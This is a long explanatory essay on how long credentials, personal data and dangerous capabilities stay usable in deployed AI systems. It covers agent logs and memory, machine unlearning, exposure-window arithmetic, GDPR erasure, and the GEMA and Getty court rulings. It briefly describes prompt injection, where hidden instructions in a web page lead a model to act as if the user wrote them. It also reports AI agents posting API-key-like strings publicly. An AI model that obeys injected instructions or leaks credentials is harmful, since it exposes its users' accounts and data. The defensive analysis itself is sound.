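# Limiting how long secrets, personal data and dangerous capabilities persist in deployed AI systems

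## What persists in a deployed AI system, and where

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software that runs it for users. That software includes a chat window or programming interface, stores of documents and past conversations, and often tools that let the model send email, edit files or call other companies' services. The system can keep sensitive material for longer than anyone intended. What matters for security is the exposure window, the time from when an unauthorised party could first obtain or use a sensitive item until the last usable copy stops working or is gone. Security engineers worried about exposure windows long before language models existed, but AI systems make the window harder to limit because they copy text into many places, rewrite it along the way, and sometimes train on it.

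The sensitive material falls into three kinds. Credentials, such as passwords, API keys and tokens, give their holder access to a system. (An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service to show which account it is acting for.) Personal or confidential data includes home addresses, medical notes and unsigned contracts. A dangerous capability is knowledge or skill in the model itself that someone could misuse, for instance to build a weapon or break into a network.

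A credential works only because a service accepts it, so the issuer can revoke it and disable every copy, including those nobody has found. A home address can't be revoked. It stays true wherever it has been copied, so the only remedy is to delete the copies. A capability has no issuer, no expiry date and no record to delete. It is spread across the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that are set during training and determine how the model behaves.

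### Where the material sits

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the result as a compressed representation of the training data, unlike a database in which an operator can look up an entry and remove it. If a developer deletes someone's record from the training data, the weights do not change until the developer trains the model again. The weights can still store particular training text that the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. The same report cites the recovery of real addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

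Weights are one location among several.

| Location | What it is | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Memorised credentials and personal data; capabilities |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights from one moment in training or release | Whatever the weights held at that moment |
| Fine-tuned model or adapter | The product of further training on a smaller dataset; an adapter is a small file of extra weights | The same, plus material from the smaller dataset |
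| Context window | The text a model can take into account at once: instructions, conversation, documents, tool results | Any credential or personal data in that text |
| Logs and transcripts | Records of requests, replies, commands and errors | Credentials and personal data, often word for word |
| Cache | A temporary store that saves the system from repeating work | Recent text or results computed from it |
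| Vector store | A database of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages so that software can search by similarity | Personal data and secrets from the indexed documents |
| Agent memory | Notes that an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) saves for later sessions | Facts about the user, summaries, sometimes credentials |

Dangerous knowledge can also be stored in the places listed in the lower rows of the table, for example as a document in a search index, and an operator can delete it from there like any other document. The model's ability to reason about such a document, or to work without it, comes from the weights.

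The contents of the context window outlast a request only if another component saves them, and in practice other components do save them and load them into later requests. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that keeps each conversation in ordinary files on disk. When the user restarts the agent in the same project without naming a session, it resumes the most recent one, so a password typed on Monday can be back in the context window on Thursday.

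Agent memory is harder to inspect than a file. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents, counts a personal attribute as stored if it appears in the agent's memory module or if the agent discloses it under direct questioning. The second test is useful because a memory list is not always available. Summaries, extracted facts and embeddings are derived copies that carry the information of an original record in another form, so a search for the original wording can miss them. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that such stores outside the model can also reintroduce information after a developer has removed it from the model.

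### An API key pasted into a chat

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a script that calls a payment service, and paste the service's API key into the chat so the agent can test the fix. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides what can happen next into five stages.

The first is introduction. Here the key was pasted in, but a key can also enter through a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration. Configuration is a common route because many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and MCP servers often need credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed them. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that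 lets services issue limited, short-lived tokens.

The key then propagates, before anyone has done anything wrong with it. It is now in the context window and the saved conversation. The agent writes it into a test command, which the execution log records. The payment service returns an error message that quotes the failed request, including the key. The agent may save the key to its memory in a note about the project, or write it directly into the repaired script, which the developer then uploads to a shared code repository. If the chat provider trains on conversations, the key may also reach the weights of a later model.

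Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often credentials were copied during ordinary work in 45 real coding-agent sessions from one developer's workstation. They found credential-like strings in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools, so the agent produced about 29 such records for every one the human typed. Some of the 1,326 are surely false alarms, because the search also matched anything that looked like a password assignment. In a stricter count, five distinct tokens accounted for 208 matches, or about 40 each. The ratio will differ elsewhere, because the data come from one person using one product (GitHub's Copilot in VS Code). The count also does not show where each string first came from or include any copies on the provider's side.

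The third stage, the trigger, is whatever turns a stored copy into a disclosure or a misuse. The best-studied trigger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them as though the user had written them. A mistake by the model can also be a trigger. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned the public posts and comments of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them, and found 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents. The scan did not establish that these were working keys. If a real key is posted publicly, removing the post does not undo the leak, because anyone may have copied the key first.

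Execution is the use of the key to read, write, delete, publish or spend, and the damage depends on what the key permits. The last stage, persistence, arises because most API keys are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A long-lived key still works outside the original chat, on another machine, months later. *Agent Authenticator* also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. Although persistence is the last stage, it is a property of the key from the day of issue, and it determines how long the trigger and execution stages remain possible.

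Kenney and colleagues conclude that a developer can design out the first two stages of the chain by keeping reusable keys out of any text the model can see, which prevents most of the copies from being made. Hiding the key does not limit execution, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation. The five stages come from analysis rather than measurement, and the researchers work for Corvic, a company with a credential vault built on this principle, but the distinction between hiding a key and limiting what an agent can do is valid regardless of the product.

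### From data lifetime to machine unlearning

Research of this kind began with passwords in computer memory. Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, studied how long software keeps sensitive data accessible and where the data spreads. They simulated an entire computer, marked every byte that came from a sensitive source such as a typed password, and tracked the marked data through the Mozilla browser, the Apache web server, Perl and the Emacs editor. These programs did almost nothing to clear the sensitive data they had handled. In *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) distinguished the ideal lifetime of data, from first write to last read, from its natural lifetime, which lasts until something else happens to overwrite it. On three machines in everyday use, they wrote recognisable 20-byte stamps into a small part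 of the memory (64 MB under Linux, a 4 MB buffer under Windows) and then released it. Between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained immediately afterwards, and between 23 KB and 3 MB remained after 14 days. On some laptops, many stamps remained even after 30 seconds without power. The researchers proposed overwriting memory with zeros on release, which typically reduced the data's lifetime to within 1.35 times the minimum and slowed most workloads by around 1%.

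Zeroing memory deals with literal copies of data, but systems also compute new data from the original. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) uses the word lineage for the network of computations and derived data that grows from an original item. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he deleted the search record. They used the term machine unlearning for reversing the effect of such data on a trained model, and proposed judging it by completeness and timeliness. Timeliness matters because the system stays vulnerable until the unlearning is finished. Retraining one malware detector to remove a single polluted sample took more than a day, while their method took less than a second.

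### Revocation, deletion, unlearning and suppression

Four different results can follow when a company reports that something is "gone".

Revocation makes a credential invalid before it would have expired, but it doesn't delete any copies. After the developer in the example revokes the payment key, dozens of copies may still be in transcripts and logs, though none of them can be used to access the payment service.

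Deletion removes a stored record. Xu and colleagues distinguish deleting a source record from deleting an item of working state, such as a cache entry or a memory note. They observe that neither establishes that the information has stopped influencing whatever depends on it. The lab member's search record was an example of this.

Unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a model. Suppression stops a model from expressing something that its weights still hold. Examples of suppression include filters that block certain answers and further training that teaches the model to reply that it does not know. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that true removal has to change the weights, because they hold the influence. But changing the weights does not guarantee removal, since refusal training also changes them and can leave the underlying knowledge recoverable.

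Researchers disagree about what counts as "unlearning". Ren and colleagues list refusal training and similar methods as "suppression-intended unlearning", whereas Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified set of training examples. The narrower usage is safer for anyone judging a claim, because under the wider one a company can report "unlearning" after only teaching its model to decline.

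The narrow meaning also has an exact statement. Call the training data D, the examples to remove the forget set F, and everything else the retain set R. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is a model trained on all the data, and let U be a procedure that takes the data, the forget set and the trained model and returns a new model. In the form that *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives, with the letters changed, U is exact unlearning if and only if

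P( U(D, F, A(D)) ) = P( A(R) )

where P stands for the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Two honest retrainings on the same data will not give identical numbers. What must match is how likely each possible model is. Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality and asks only that the two distributions lie within some stated distance of each other.

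Retraining from scratch on R trivially satisfies the definition, as *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) observed when it set out an early version. Its example was UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, which had told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. By then, researchers had already trained thousands of models on its records. The difficulty is therefore the time and computation that retraining takes, and methods for avoiding a full retraining are a separate topic.

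Exact unlearning gives a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, which does not guarantee that every fact in that set is gone. If a phone number appears in two documents and only one is in the forget set, a perfectly unlearned model may still produce the number, because a model trained on the other document alone might do so. By contrast, a model that refuses every question about the person does not behave as a retrained model would. Yoon and colleagues criticise common tests because they can reward such refusals by treating a low score for correct answers as success.

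The definition often can't be applied to dangerous capabilities, because nobody can list the forget set. Xu and colleagues note that a capability may derive from unknown records. Where a capability begins and ends is also a matter of policy. Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing help with bomb-making means removing only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Even when the source is known, it may be unclear what to remove. In another of their examples, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later remove their influence. The model may fail on every problem in that collection and still owe its general skill at mathematics to it. Whether that skill should be removed depends on whether a model trained without the collection would have had it, and finding out for certain requires the full retraining that the developer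 hoped to avoid.

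## Listing the copies and measuring how long each stays usable

To shorten an exposure window, an operator must first find out where the copies are and when each one stops being usable. Suppose a customer asks an online shop to remove her old home address. Her request concerns at least six copies: those in the customer database, the support agent's notes about customers, the search index of past support tickets, the cache of recent replies, the nightly backups, and the records of the courier company that receives the address with every order.

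### Drawing up the inventory

Xu and colleagues represent a deployed system as components joined by directed links. The components include models, indexes, caches, memories, tools and other agents. A link runs from one component to another if information in the first could reach the second or influence its behaviour, for instance through copying or synchronisation. A link does not show that any information has actually travelled along it.

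The operator begins with the places that hold the item directly, here the row in the customer database. From there the operator follows every outgoing link, adds any derived copies, and repeats the search from each of those until nothing new turns up. The last step is to look for anything that could put the address back, such as a backup or a replica that was offline during the deletion. Xu and colleagues call the full collection the closure. In simplified notation,

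closure = seed ∪ descendants ∪ restorers

where ∪ means "together with". The formula defines what belongs on the list, but it doesn't find anything. In their own example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response. Deleting the record leaves the cached response in place, and a snapshot could later restore the record.

Each entry also needs to list who can change that copy and who can inspect it. The shop controls its database, but it can only ask the courier to delete the address. A reply of "done" may mean only that someone received the request, and Xu and colleagues don't count it as control or verified removal. The courier's copy therefore stays on the list, marked as unresolved. Under their rules, an operator can't turn a failure into a pass by dropping the components that failed or that nobody could test.

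Some copies are easy to overlook because software makes them. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) analysed recorded page loads from about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in the compiled bundles that build software assembles for the live site, so a search of the source code would have missed them. Another 16% were in third-party files.

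Lists of copies also often miss old versions. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), a report from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes a Docker software package, which stores files in layers. A developer had deleted a credentials file in a later layer, but the token was still readable in an earlier one. GitGuardian notes that, similarly, removing a key from a file in Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to source code, leaves the key in the project's history.

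A search by meaning can find derived copies of a customer's address that an exact search misses, such as a summary that says "lives near the old harbour", but it may also return text about other customers on the same street. Good lineage records, which show what each copy was derived from, reduce both missed copies and false matches. A detailed lineage log can itself contain the address, and then it also belongs on the list of copies.

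Xu and colleagues organise the whole job into seven stages, which work well as a checklist.

| Stage | What the operator should have at the end | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An authorised statement of what to remove and what to keep | The target is ambiguous |
| Scope | A map of the components and who controls each | An outside copy stays hidden |
| Localize | The closure, and the routes by which the item could resurface | A derived copy is missing |
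| Execute | Recorded changes at each location | Some influence remains |
| Propagate | Updated copies and a log of their status | A replica is out of date |
| Verify | Test results for the routes | Nobody tested a way of recovering the item |
| Maintain | Repeat tests after later changes, and a revised claim | The item comes back |

At the request stage, the shop has to decide whether "my old address" covers past invoices, and it should not delete everything it knows about the street. Order matters at the execute and propagate stages, because if the shop deletes the database row before clearing the cache, the agent can still disclose the address in the meantime. For verification, Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of identified routes that were tested and the share that passed. If the shop identifies six routes, tests five and passes four, the shares are 5/6 and 4/6. Splitting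 one route into two changes these fractions without changing the system, so they are comparable only between inventories that divide routes in the same way. Even a perfect score does not account for copies missing from the list.

### The exposure window and its parts

The window starts when an unauthorised party could first obtain or use the item. That is often later than the item's creation and earlier than its discovery in the wrong place. If copy number i stops being usable at time tᵢ, then

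exposure window = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) − t_start

The formula uses the maximum because an intruder needs only one usable copy. For the shop, the end times might look like this, counting from the day it deletes the database row.

| Copy | Made from | Who controls it | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database row | Customer's form | Shop | Day 0 |
| Agent's note | Database row | Shop | Day 0 |
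| Search index | Support tickets | Shop | Day 1, after a rebuild |
| Cached reply | Agent's note | Hosting company | Day 2, when the entry expires |
| Backups | Database | Shop | Day 35, when the shop overwrites the last one |
| Delivery records | Database | Courier | Unknown |

The shop might truthfully report that it deleted the record on day 0, although its own copies last until day 35 and the full window has no known end. Clearing the cache within a minute would not change either result. Keeping backups for 14 days would shorten the shop's part of the window by three weeks.

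A revocable credential doesn't need a separate end time for each copy. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each live secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. Revoking the secret disables all eight copies, so they share one end time, which is when the last server stops accepting it.

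The time before that end divides into four delays:

window = detection + decision + revocation + propagation

Suppose a developer uploads a payment key at 09:00 on Monday to a code repository that outside contractors can read without authorisation to use the key. A scanner finds it at 09:00 on Wednesday, which makes the detection delay 48 hours. The team then takes six hours to work out what will break if the key stops working, and another hour to install a replacement and revoke the old key. One gateway remembers for 30 minutes that the key was valid, so it goes on accepting it until 16:30. The window is 55.5 hours, and detection accounts for 86% of it. Faster revocation could save at most an hour, while a daily scan would save at least a day. (If the key expires by itself before 16:30 on Wednesday, the window ends then.)

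The 2025 GitGuardian report cites an average of 292 days to identify and remediate a breach involving stolen credentials. A security team can't tell from this single total which delay to work on.

Demir and colleagues traced the keys they had found back through older crawls, which showed an average exposure of 12 months. After they emailed the affected organisations, about half of the exposed credentials were gone from the sites within two weeks, so many owners had probably not known about the exposure. But removing a key from a page does not revoke it. GitGuardian found cases where owners closed public access to a store of Docker images and the exposed keys still worked afterwards.

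Organisations can take a long time to decide to revoke a secret, even after a warning. According to GitGuardian, teams copy a key into build systems, packaged software and suppliers' tools, and then dare not replace it because they don't know what will break. An inventory of the copies would help them find out. It also helps to know who else can revoke a secret. In joint research with Google on leaked private keys for website certificates, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and had a response rate under 10%. When the researchers directly contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, the authorities revoked them.

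An exposure window measures the maximum possible exposure, not observed misuse. Access logs can reveal misuse, but a log with no sign of it doesn't shorten the window, because a thief with a bearer token may look like its owner, and an intruder who copied a document can read it later without touching the company's servers. A long window doesn't prove harm either. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, such as keys to test systems. When misuse does happen, it can expose more data and so start another exposure window. Demir and colleagues describe Uber's 2016 breach, in which attackers used a cloud key from code on GitHub to reach private data on 57 million users. Revoking the key ended the attackers' access through it but didn't affect any data they had already copied.

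### Counting live tokens across a fleet

A company that runs thousands of agents also needs to know how many credentials are usable at once. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average:

live tokens = issue rate × average token lifetime

If the fleet issues 6,000 tokens an hour, it issues 100 a minute. With a token lifetime of 15 minutes, someone who copied every token in the system at one instant would hold 1,500 working credentials, the ones issued in the last 15 minutes. Shortening the lifetime to 2 minutes would reduce that to 200.

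The law holds for long-run averages in a stable system even when lifetimes differ, so a few long-lived tokens can show up clearly in the total. If a configuration mistake gives 1% of the tokens a 24-hour lifetime, those 60 an hour account for 1,440 live tokens, and the total almost doubles, from 1,500 to 2,925. If keys never expire and nobody revokes them, the number of live keys never levels off, because each new key adds to it.

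The calculation above assumes that a shorter lifetime leaves the issue rate unchanged, which is reasonable if each token serves one quick call. But if 1,000 agents need access all day, each with one token at a time, 1,000 tokens are live whatever the lifetime. Cutting the lifetime from 15 minutes to 2 then raises the issue rate from 4,000 to 30,000 an hour without reducing the number of live tokens. It does reduce the average time left on a token stolen at a random moment, from 7.5 minutes to 1 minute. Choosing the lifetime is part of designing agent credentials.

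### How long leaked keys stay valid

Most leaked keys stay usable for years. GitGuardian retested a group of credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. Nearly 70% were still valid in January 2025, and more than 64% were still valid in January 2026.

These two figures give a rough rate of revocation. If a constant share of the surviving keys dies in each small interval, the yearly rate r satisfies 0.64 = 0.70 × e^(−r), so

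r = ln(0.70 / 0.64) ≈ 0.09 per year

or about 9% a year. The half-life, the time in which half of the remaining keys would stop working, is ln 2 / 0.09, or nearly 8 years. This is sensitive to rounding. If the true shares were 69.5% and 64.5%, the half-life would be more than 9 years.

Freshly leaked secrets also stop working faster than 9% a year. In GitGuardian's chart by year, 77% of the secrets from 2025 were still valid, along with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the 2025 leaks were spread evenly over the year, their average age at the start of 2026 was about six months, and a 9% annual rate would have left roughly 96% valid. An earlier GitGuardian report found that 10% of exposed secrets had stopped working within five days, a larger loss than the 9% rate would produce in a year. Owners who revoke their keys seem to do it early. The 9% rate describes the keys that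 remain, many of which may belong to people who have forgotten them or never read the warning.

However, the chart compares different groups of keys rather than following one group over time. The share of 2022 keys still valid fell by about six percentage points during 2025, yet the 2023 bar is only two points above the 2022 bar, so the groups must differ in some way. One difference may be the type of key. GitGuardian reports that cloud credentials rose from just under 10% of still-valid exposed secrets in 2023 to almost 16% in 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13% to less than 7%.

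### Windows that have not ended yet

If a key still works, the full length of its exposure window is unknown. Leaving such keys out of an average makes revocation look faster than it is, because this tends to leave out the slowest cases. Treating their exposure windows as if they ended today also makes the average too short.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can account for secrets that still work when a study ends. Suppose a company follows five leaked keys. It revokes three of them 1, 3 and 8 months after they leak. The other two still work when the study ends, 6 and 12 months after their leaks. The three revoked keys stayed usable for an average of 4 months. Counting the other two as if they had been revoked when the study ended raises the average to 6 months. Both averages are too low, because those two keys remain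 usable after the study ends.

The Kaplan–Meier method instead calculates, at each revocation, what share of the keys still under observation survived it. One of five keys is revoked at month 1, which leaves 80%. One of the remaining four is revoked at month 3, which leaves 60%. Observation of another key ends at month 6, so only two are still under observation at month 8, when one of them is revoked. That halves the estimated surviving share from 60% to 30%. The estimated median is therefore 8 months, twice the naive average. The method assumes that keys with short follow-up resemble the others, which may not hold if the newest keys are mostly of a different type.

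Infrequent tests make it uncertain when a key stopped working. An annual retest can only place the date somewhere in the year since the last test. Demir and colleagues checked daily for the first two weeks after their emails and once more on day 172, so they can date early responses to within a day, but later ones only to the months between the last two checks.

Their 12-month average is also too short in one respect, because they could look back at most five years and every key in the sample still worked when they found it, so none of the exposures had ended. But a snapshot also over-represents long-lived keys, which lengthens the average. Suppose 10 keys that last one month and one key that lasts 24 months leak every month. By Little's law, a snapshot would contain on average 10 of the first kind and 24 of the second, so the long-lived keys would make up 9% of leaks but 71% of the snapshot.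 The 12-month average is therefore evidence that long exposures are common on websites, but it's a poor estimate of how long a typical leaked key lasts.

GitGuardian's yearly group avoids the snapshot problem because it follows keys from detection. But it omits keys that their issuers disabled before GitGuardian's first check, and GitGuardian says that GitHub's arrangements with providers such as OpenAI lead to quick invalidation. The group also includes only secrets that appeared in public code and that software can test automatically. In GitGuardian's customer data, 46% of critical secrets had no such test. The 2026 report's methodology doesn't give the size of the 2022 group, and the company sells remedies for the problem it measures. The retests are good evidence that public, testable keys can remain usable for years, but they don't measure how long keys last in private chat logs or agent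 memories, or how many of the surviving keys anyone has misused.

### Memorised text and capabilities

No service starts rejecting memorised text at a given moment, but the inventory can still record some dates. The window opens when outsiders can first query or download a model whose weights hold the text. If only the developer hosts the model, the window closes once the developer has stopped serving every version with that text and destroyed the last checkpoint. If the developer has published the weights, there is no end date to record, since anyone may keep a copy. The inventory should also record the date an output filter starts, labelled as suppression.

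When a developer tries to unlearn the text, the completion date shows only when the procedure finished. Xu and colleagues propose testing at that point and again at stated times afterwards, including after further training or after an index is rebuilt. Passing shows only that the tests did not recover the text by the routes, under the conditions and at the times tried. The inventory can therefore record that certain tests on certain dates failed to recover the phone number, which is weaker than giving an expiry time.

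It is harder to date the start and end of a capability. An evaluator can only place the start between the last test the model failed and the first it passed, and a better way of prompting may later show that the model had the ability all along. The end needs separate entries for permission and ability, because an operator can revoke an agent's access to a tool at a recorded minute while the agent's skill with the tool remains in the weights. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with a method called ToolDelete, which retrained a model to lose its skill with 20% of its tools. Its score on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on the others barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3. A lower score doesn't by itself establish that the capability has ended, so someone has to choose a score that counts as low enough, record when the model first fell below it, and test again after every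 later round of training.

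## Deadlines set by law, by courts and by retention policy

An inventory shows when each copy stopped being usable. For personal data, someone also has to compare those dates with the removal deadlines set by law, a court or the company's own policy. Data protection law covers information about people, and copyright law covers works such as songs and photographs, so neither sets a deadline for removing a dangerous capability from a model.

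### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 17, people can require a controller to erase data about them if one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the most common ones. The controller may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for, may have processed them unlawfully, or may have no other legal basis after the person withdraws consent. The person may also object to the processing, in which case the controller must erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to continue.

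*Article 17 right to erasure* lets a controller refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Other exceptions protect freedom of expression, public health, and any archives, research or statistics that the erasure would harm. The online shop from the earlier example no longer needs its customer's old address for deliveries, but if tax law obliges it to keep past invoices, it can keep the address on them. That doesn't entitle it to leave the address in the support agent's notes.

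Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* explains that a controller must respond to an erasure request without undue delay and in any event within one month. Article 12 allows two further months if requests are complex or numerous, provided the controller tells the person about the extension within the first month. These deadlines apply to the response, in which the controller reports what it has done. Article 17 requires the erasure itself to happen "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. A company can therefore reply on time while copies remain in its backups, and whether the remaining delay is "undue" depends on the circumstances.

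Ren and colleagues note that if the controller has made the data public, it must also take reasonable technical steps to inform others processing the data of the request. Article 19 requires it to notify recipients too, which for the shop means telling the courier.

### Whether weights hold personal data

A request for erasure can apply to a model only if its weights hold personal data. Otherwise the request covers only the training data, logs and other stored copies. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data.

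The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not. The Board reasons that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, as mathematical objects that differ from the original records but still contain their information. This encoding makes no legal difference, because information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. The Board also includes inaccurate personal data that someone obtains from the model's statistical inferences.

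Some models fail the Board's test by design, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For the rest, a regulator decides case by case whether the model is anonymous, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Two things must both be very unlikely, given all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and
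- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

The controller has to supply the documentation for this. The Board's test concerns what people can get out of the model, whereas exact unlearning is defined by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. A perfectly unlearned model that still reveals someone's phone number, learned from a document outside the forget set, isn't anonymous. Conversely, a model whose behaviour still depends slightly on a person's medical note hasn't unlearned it, but could count as anonymous if no realistic attack would reveal anything about that person.

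An output filter protects mainly against extraction through queries. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter, so a filter is more useful on a model that only the developer hosts than on one that anyone can download. The Board lists filters, and later training that tries to "remove or suppress" personal data, among the measures that may help a company justify processing based on its own legitimate interests. That is different from accepting suppression as erasure. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

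The opinion is guidance for national regulators, who must take the utmost account of it. It doesn't settle whether any particular model is anonymous, and the Board warns that its reasoning has to be read in light of fast-changing technology.

### Whether weights are copies of works

A week apart in November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers to a similar question in copyright law.

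The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA, the society that manages music authors' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, but they disagreed about whether the models stored them. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that GEMA argued GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their parameters, since the models could reproduce them almost identically. OpenAI answered that the models reflect statistical patterns from the whole dataset and store no specific texts, and that any lyrics in a reply result from the user's prompt. It also relied on the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material.

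On 11 November the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims, relying on research into memorisation and on the models' outputs. Simple requests such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" could produce large parts of the originals, too long and complex to be a coincidence. The replies contained some invented passages, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognisable. OpenAI wanted GEMA to identify which parts of the text were stored in the model, but the court held that it was enough for the model to generate word sequences that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

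The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values rather than as a plain copy. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court read the mining exception as covering the copies a developer makes while preparing training material, but not the training of the model itself.

The London case began as a much broader claim. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main copyright claims at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability did not deny copying Getty's images during training, but its witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, where UK copyright law does not apply. Getty said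 it dropped its claim about the generated images because Stability had agreed to block the prompts that produced them.

That left secondary infringement, which includes importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability replied that the weights encode statistical relationships and that nobody can reconstruct the original images from them, according to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*. On 4 November the High Court sided with Stability. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports that the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion had not.

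Both courts could be right on their facts. Memorisation varies from item to item, so one model may hold a famous chorus nearly word for word while another retains nothing recognisable of a particular photograph. The Munich court also had the reproduced lyrics as evidence, whereas no claim about copied outputs remained by the end of the London trial. The courts disagree about what "storing" a work means. The Munich court treated a model's ability to reproduce a work as evidence that the model contained it. The London judge looked for a copy inside the model and had little occasion to decide what follows if a model does return a work on request. The Munich approach is easier to apply because reproduction can be tested from outside the model, and it is close to the EDPB's question about what people can obtain from a model.

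Neither ruling was final. OpenAI appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports its complaint that the judgment misunderstands how models work, since they hold no copies of training data that anyone could call up. There was no final decision by the end of July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. In London, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing the following year.

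Meanwhile the Munich chamber had applied its view to music. In a case against Suno, whose software generates songs, GEMA entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* notes that the prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno blamed the similarities on general patterns the model had learned and on GEMA's elaborate prompts, which it said had narrowed the range of possible results. The court nevertheless found, in a judgment that was also not final, that the model itself contained reproductions of the music. Entering a song's full lyrics steers the model more than asking for the lyrics by title, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary users would get by accident, but it is still evidence of memorisation because the prompts didn't include the tunes.

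The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked it whether training a language model amounts to reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception covers that training. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that he recommended leaving the training questions unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles. He added that the exception should in principle allow training on works that the developer accessed lawfully and whose owners had not opted out. His reading of the exception is broader than the Munich court's, but his opinion doesn't bind the judges.

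### Orders to change or erase a model

A ruling that a model contains protected material doesn't remove it. The Munich court acknowledged that training data is hard to take out of a model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require filters, internal rules on outputs, licences, or retraining for future versions. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but it leaves them stored in the weights, which the court also treated as an infringement. A licence makes the use lawful without removing anything. Retraining without the lyrics would deal with the storage, but only in the new model. The court's order on storage, as Hogan Lovells describe it, concerns infrastructure in Germany, so full compliance might not end the exposure window elsewhere.

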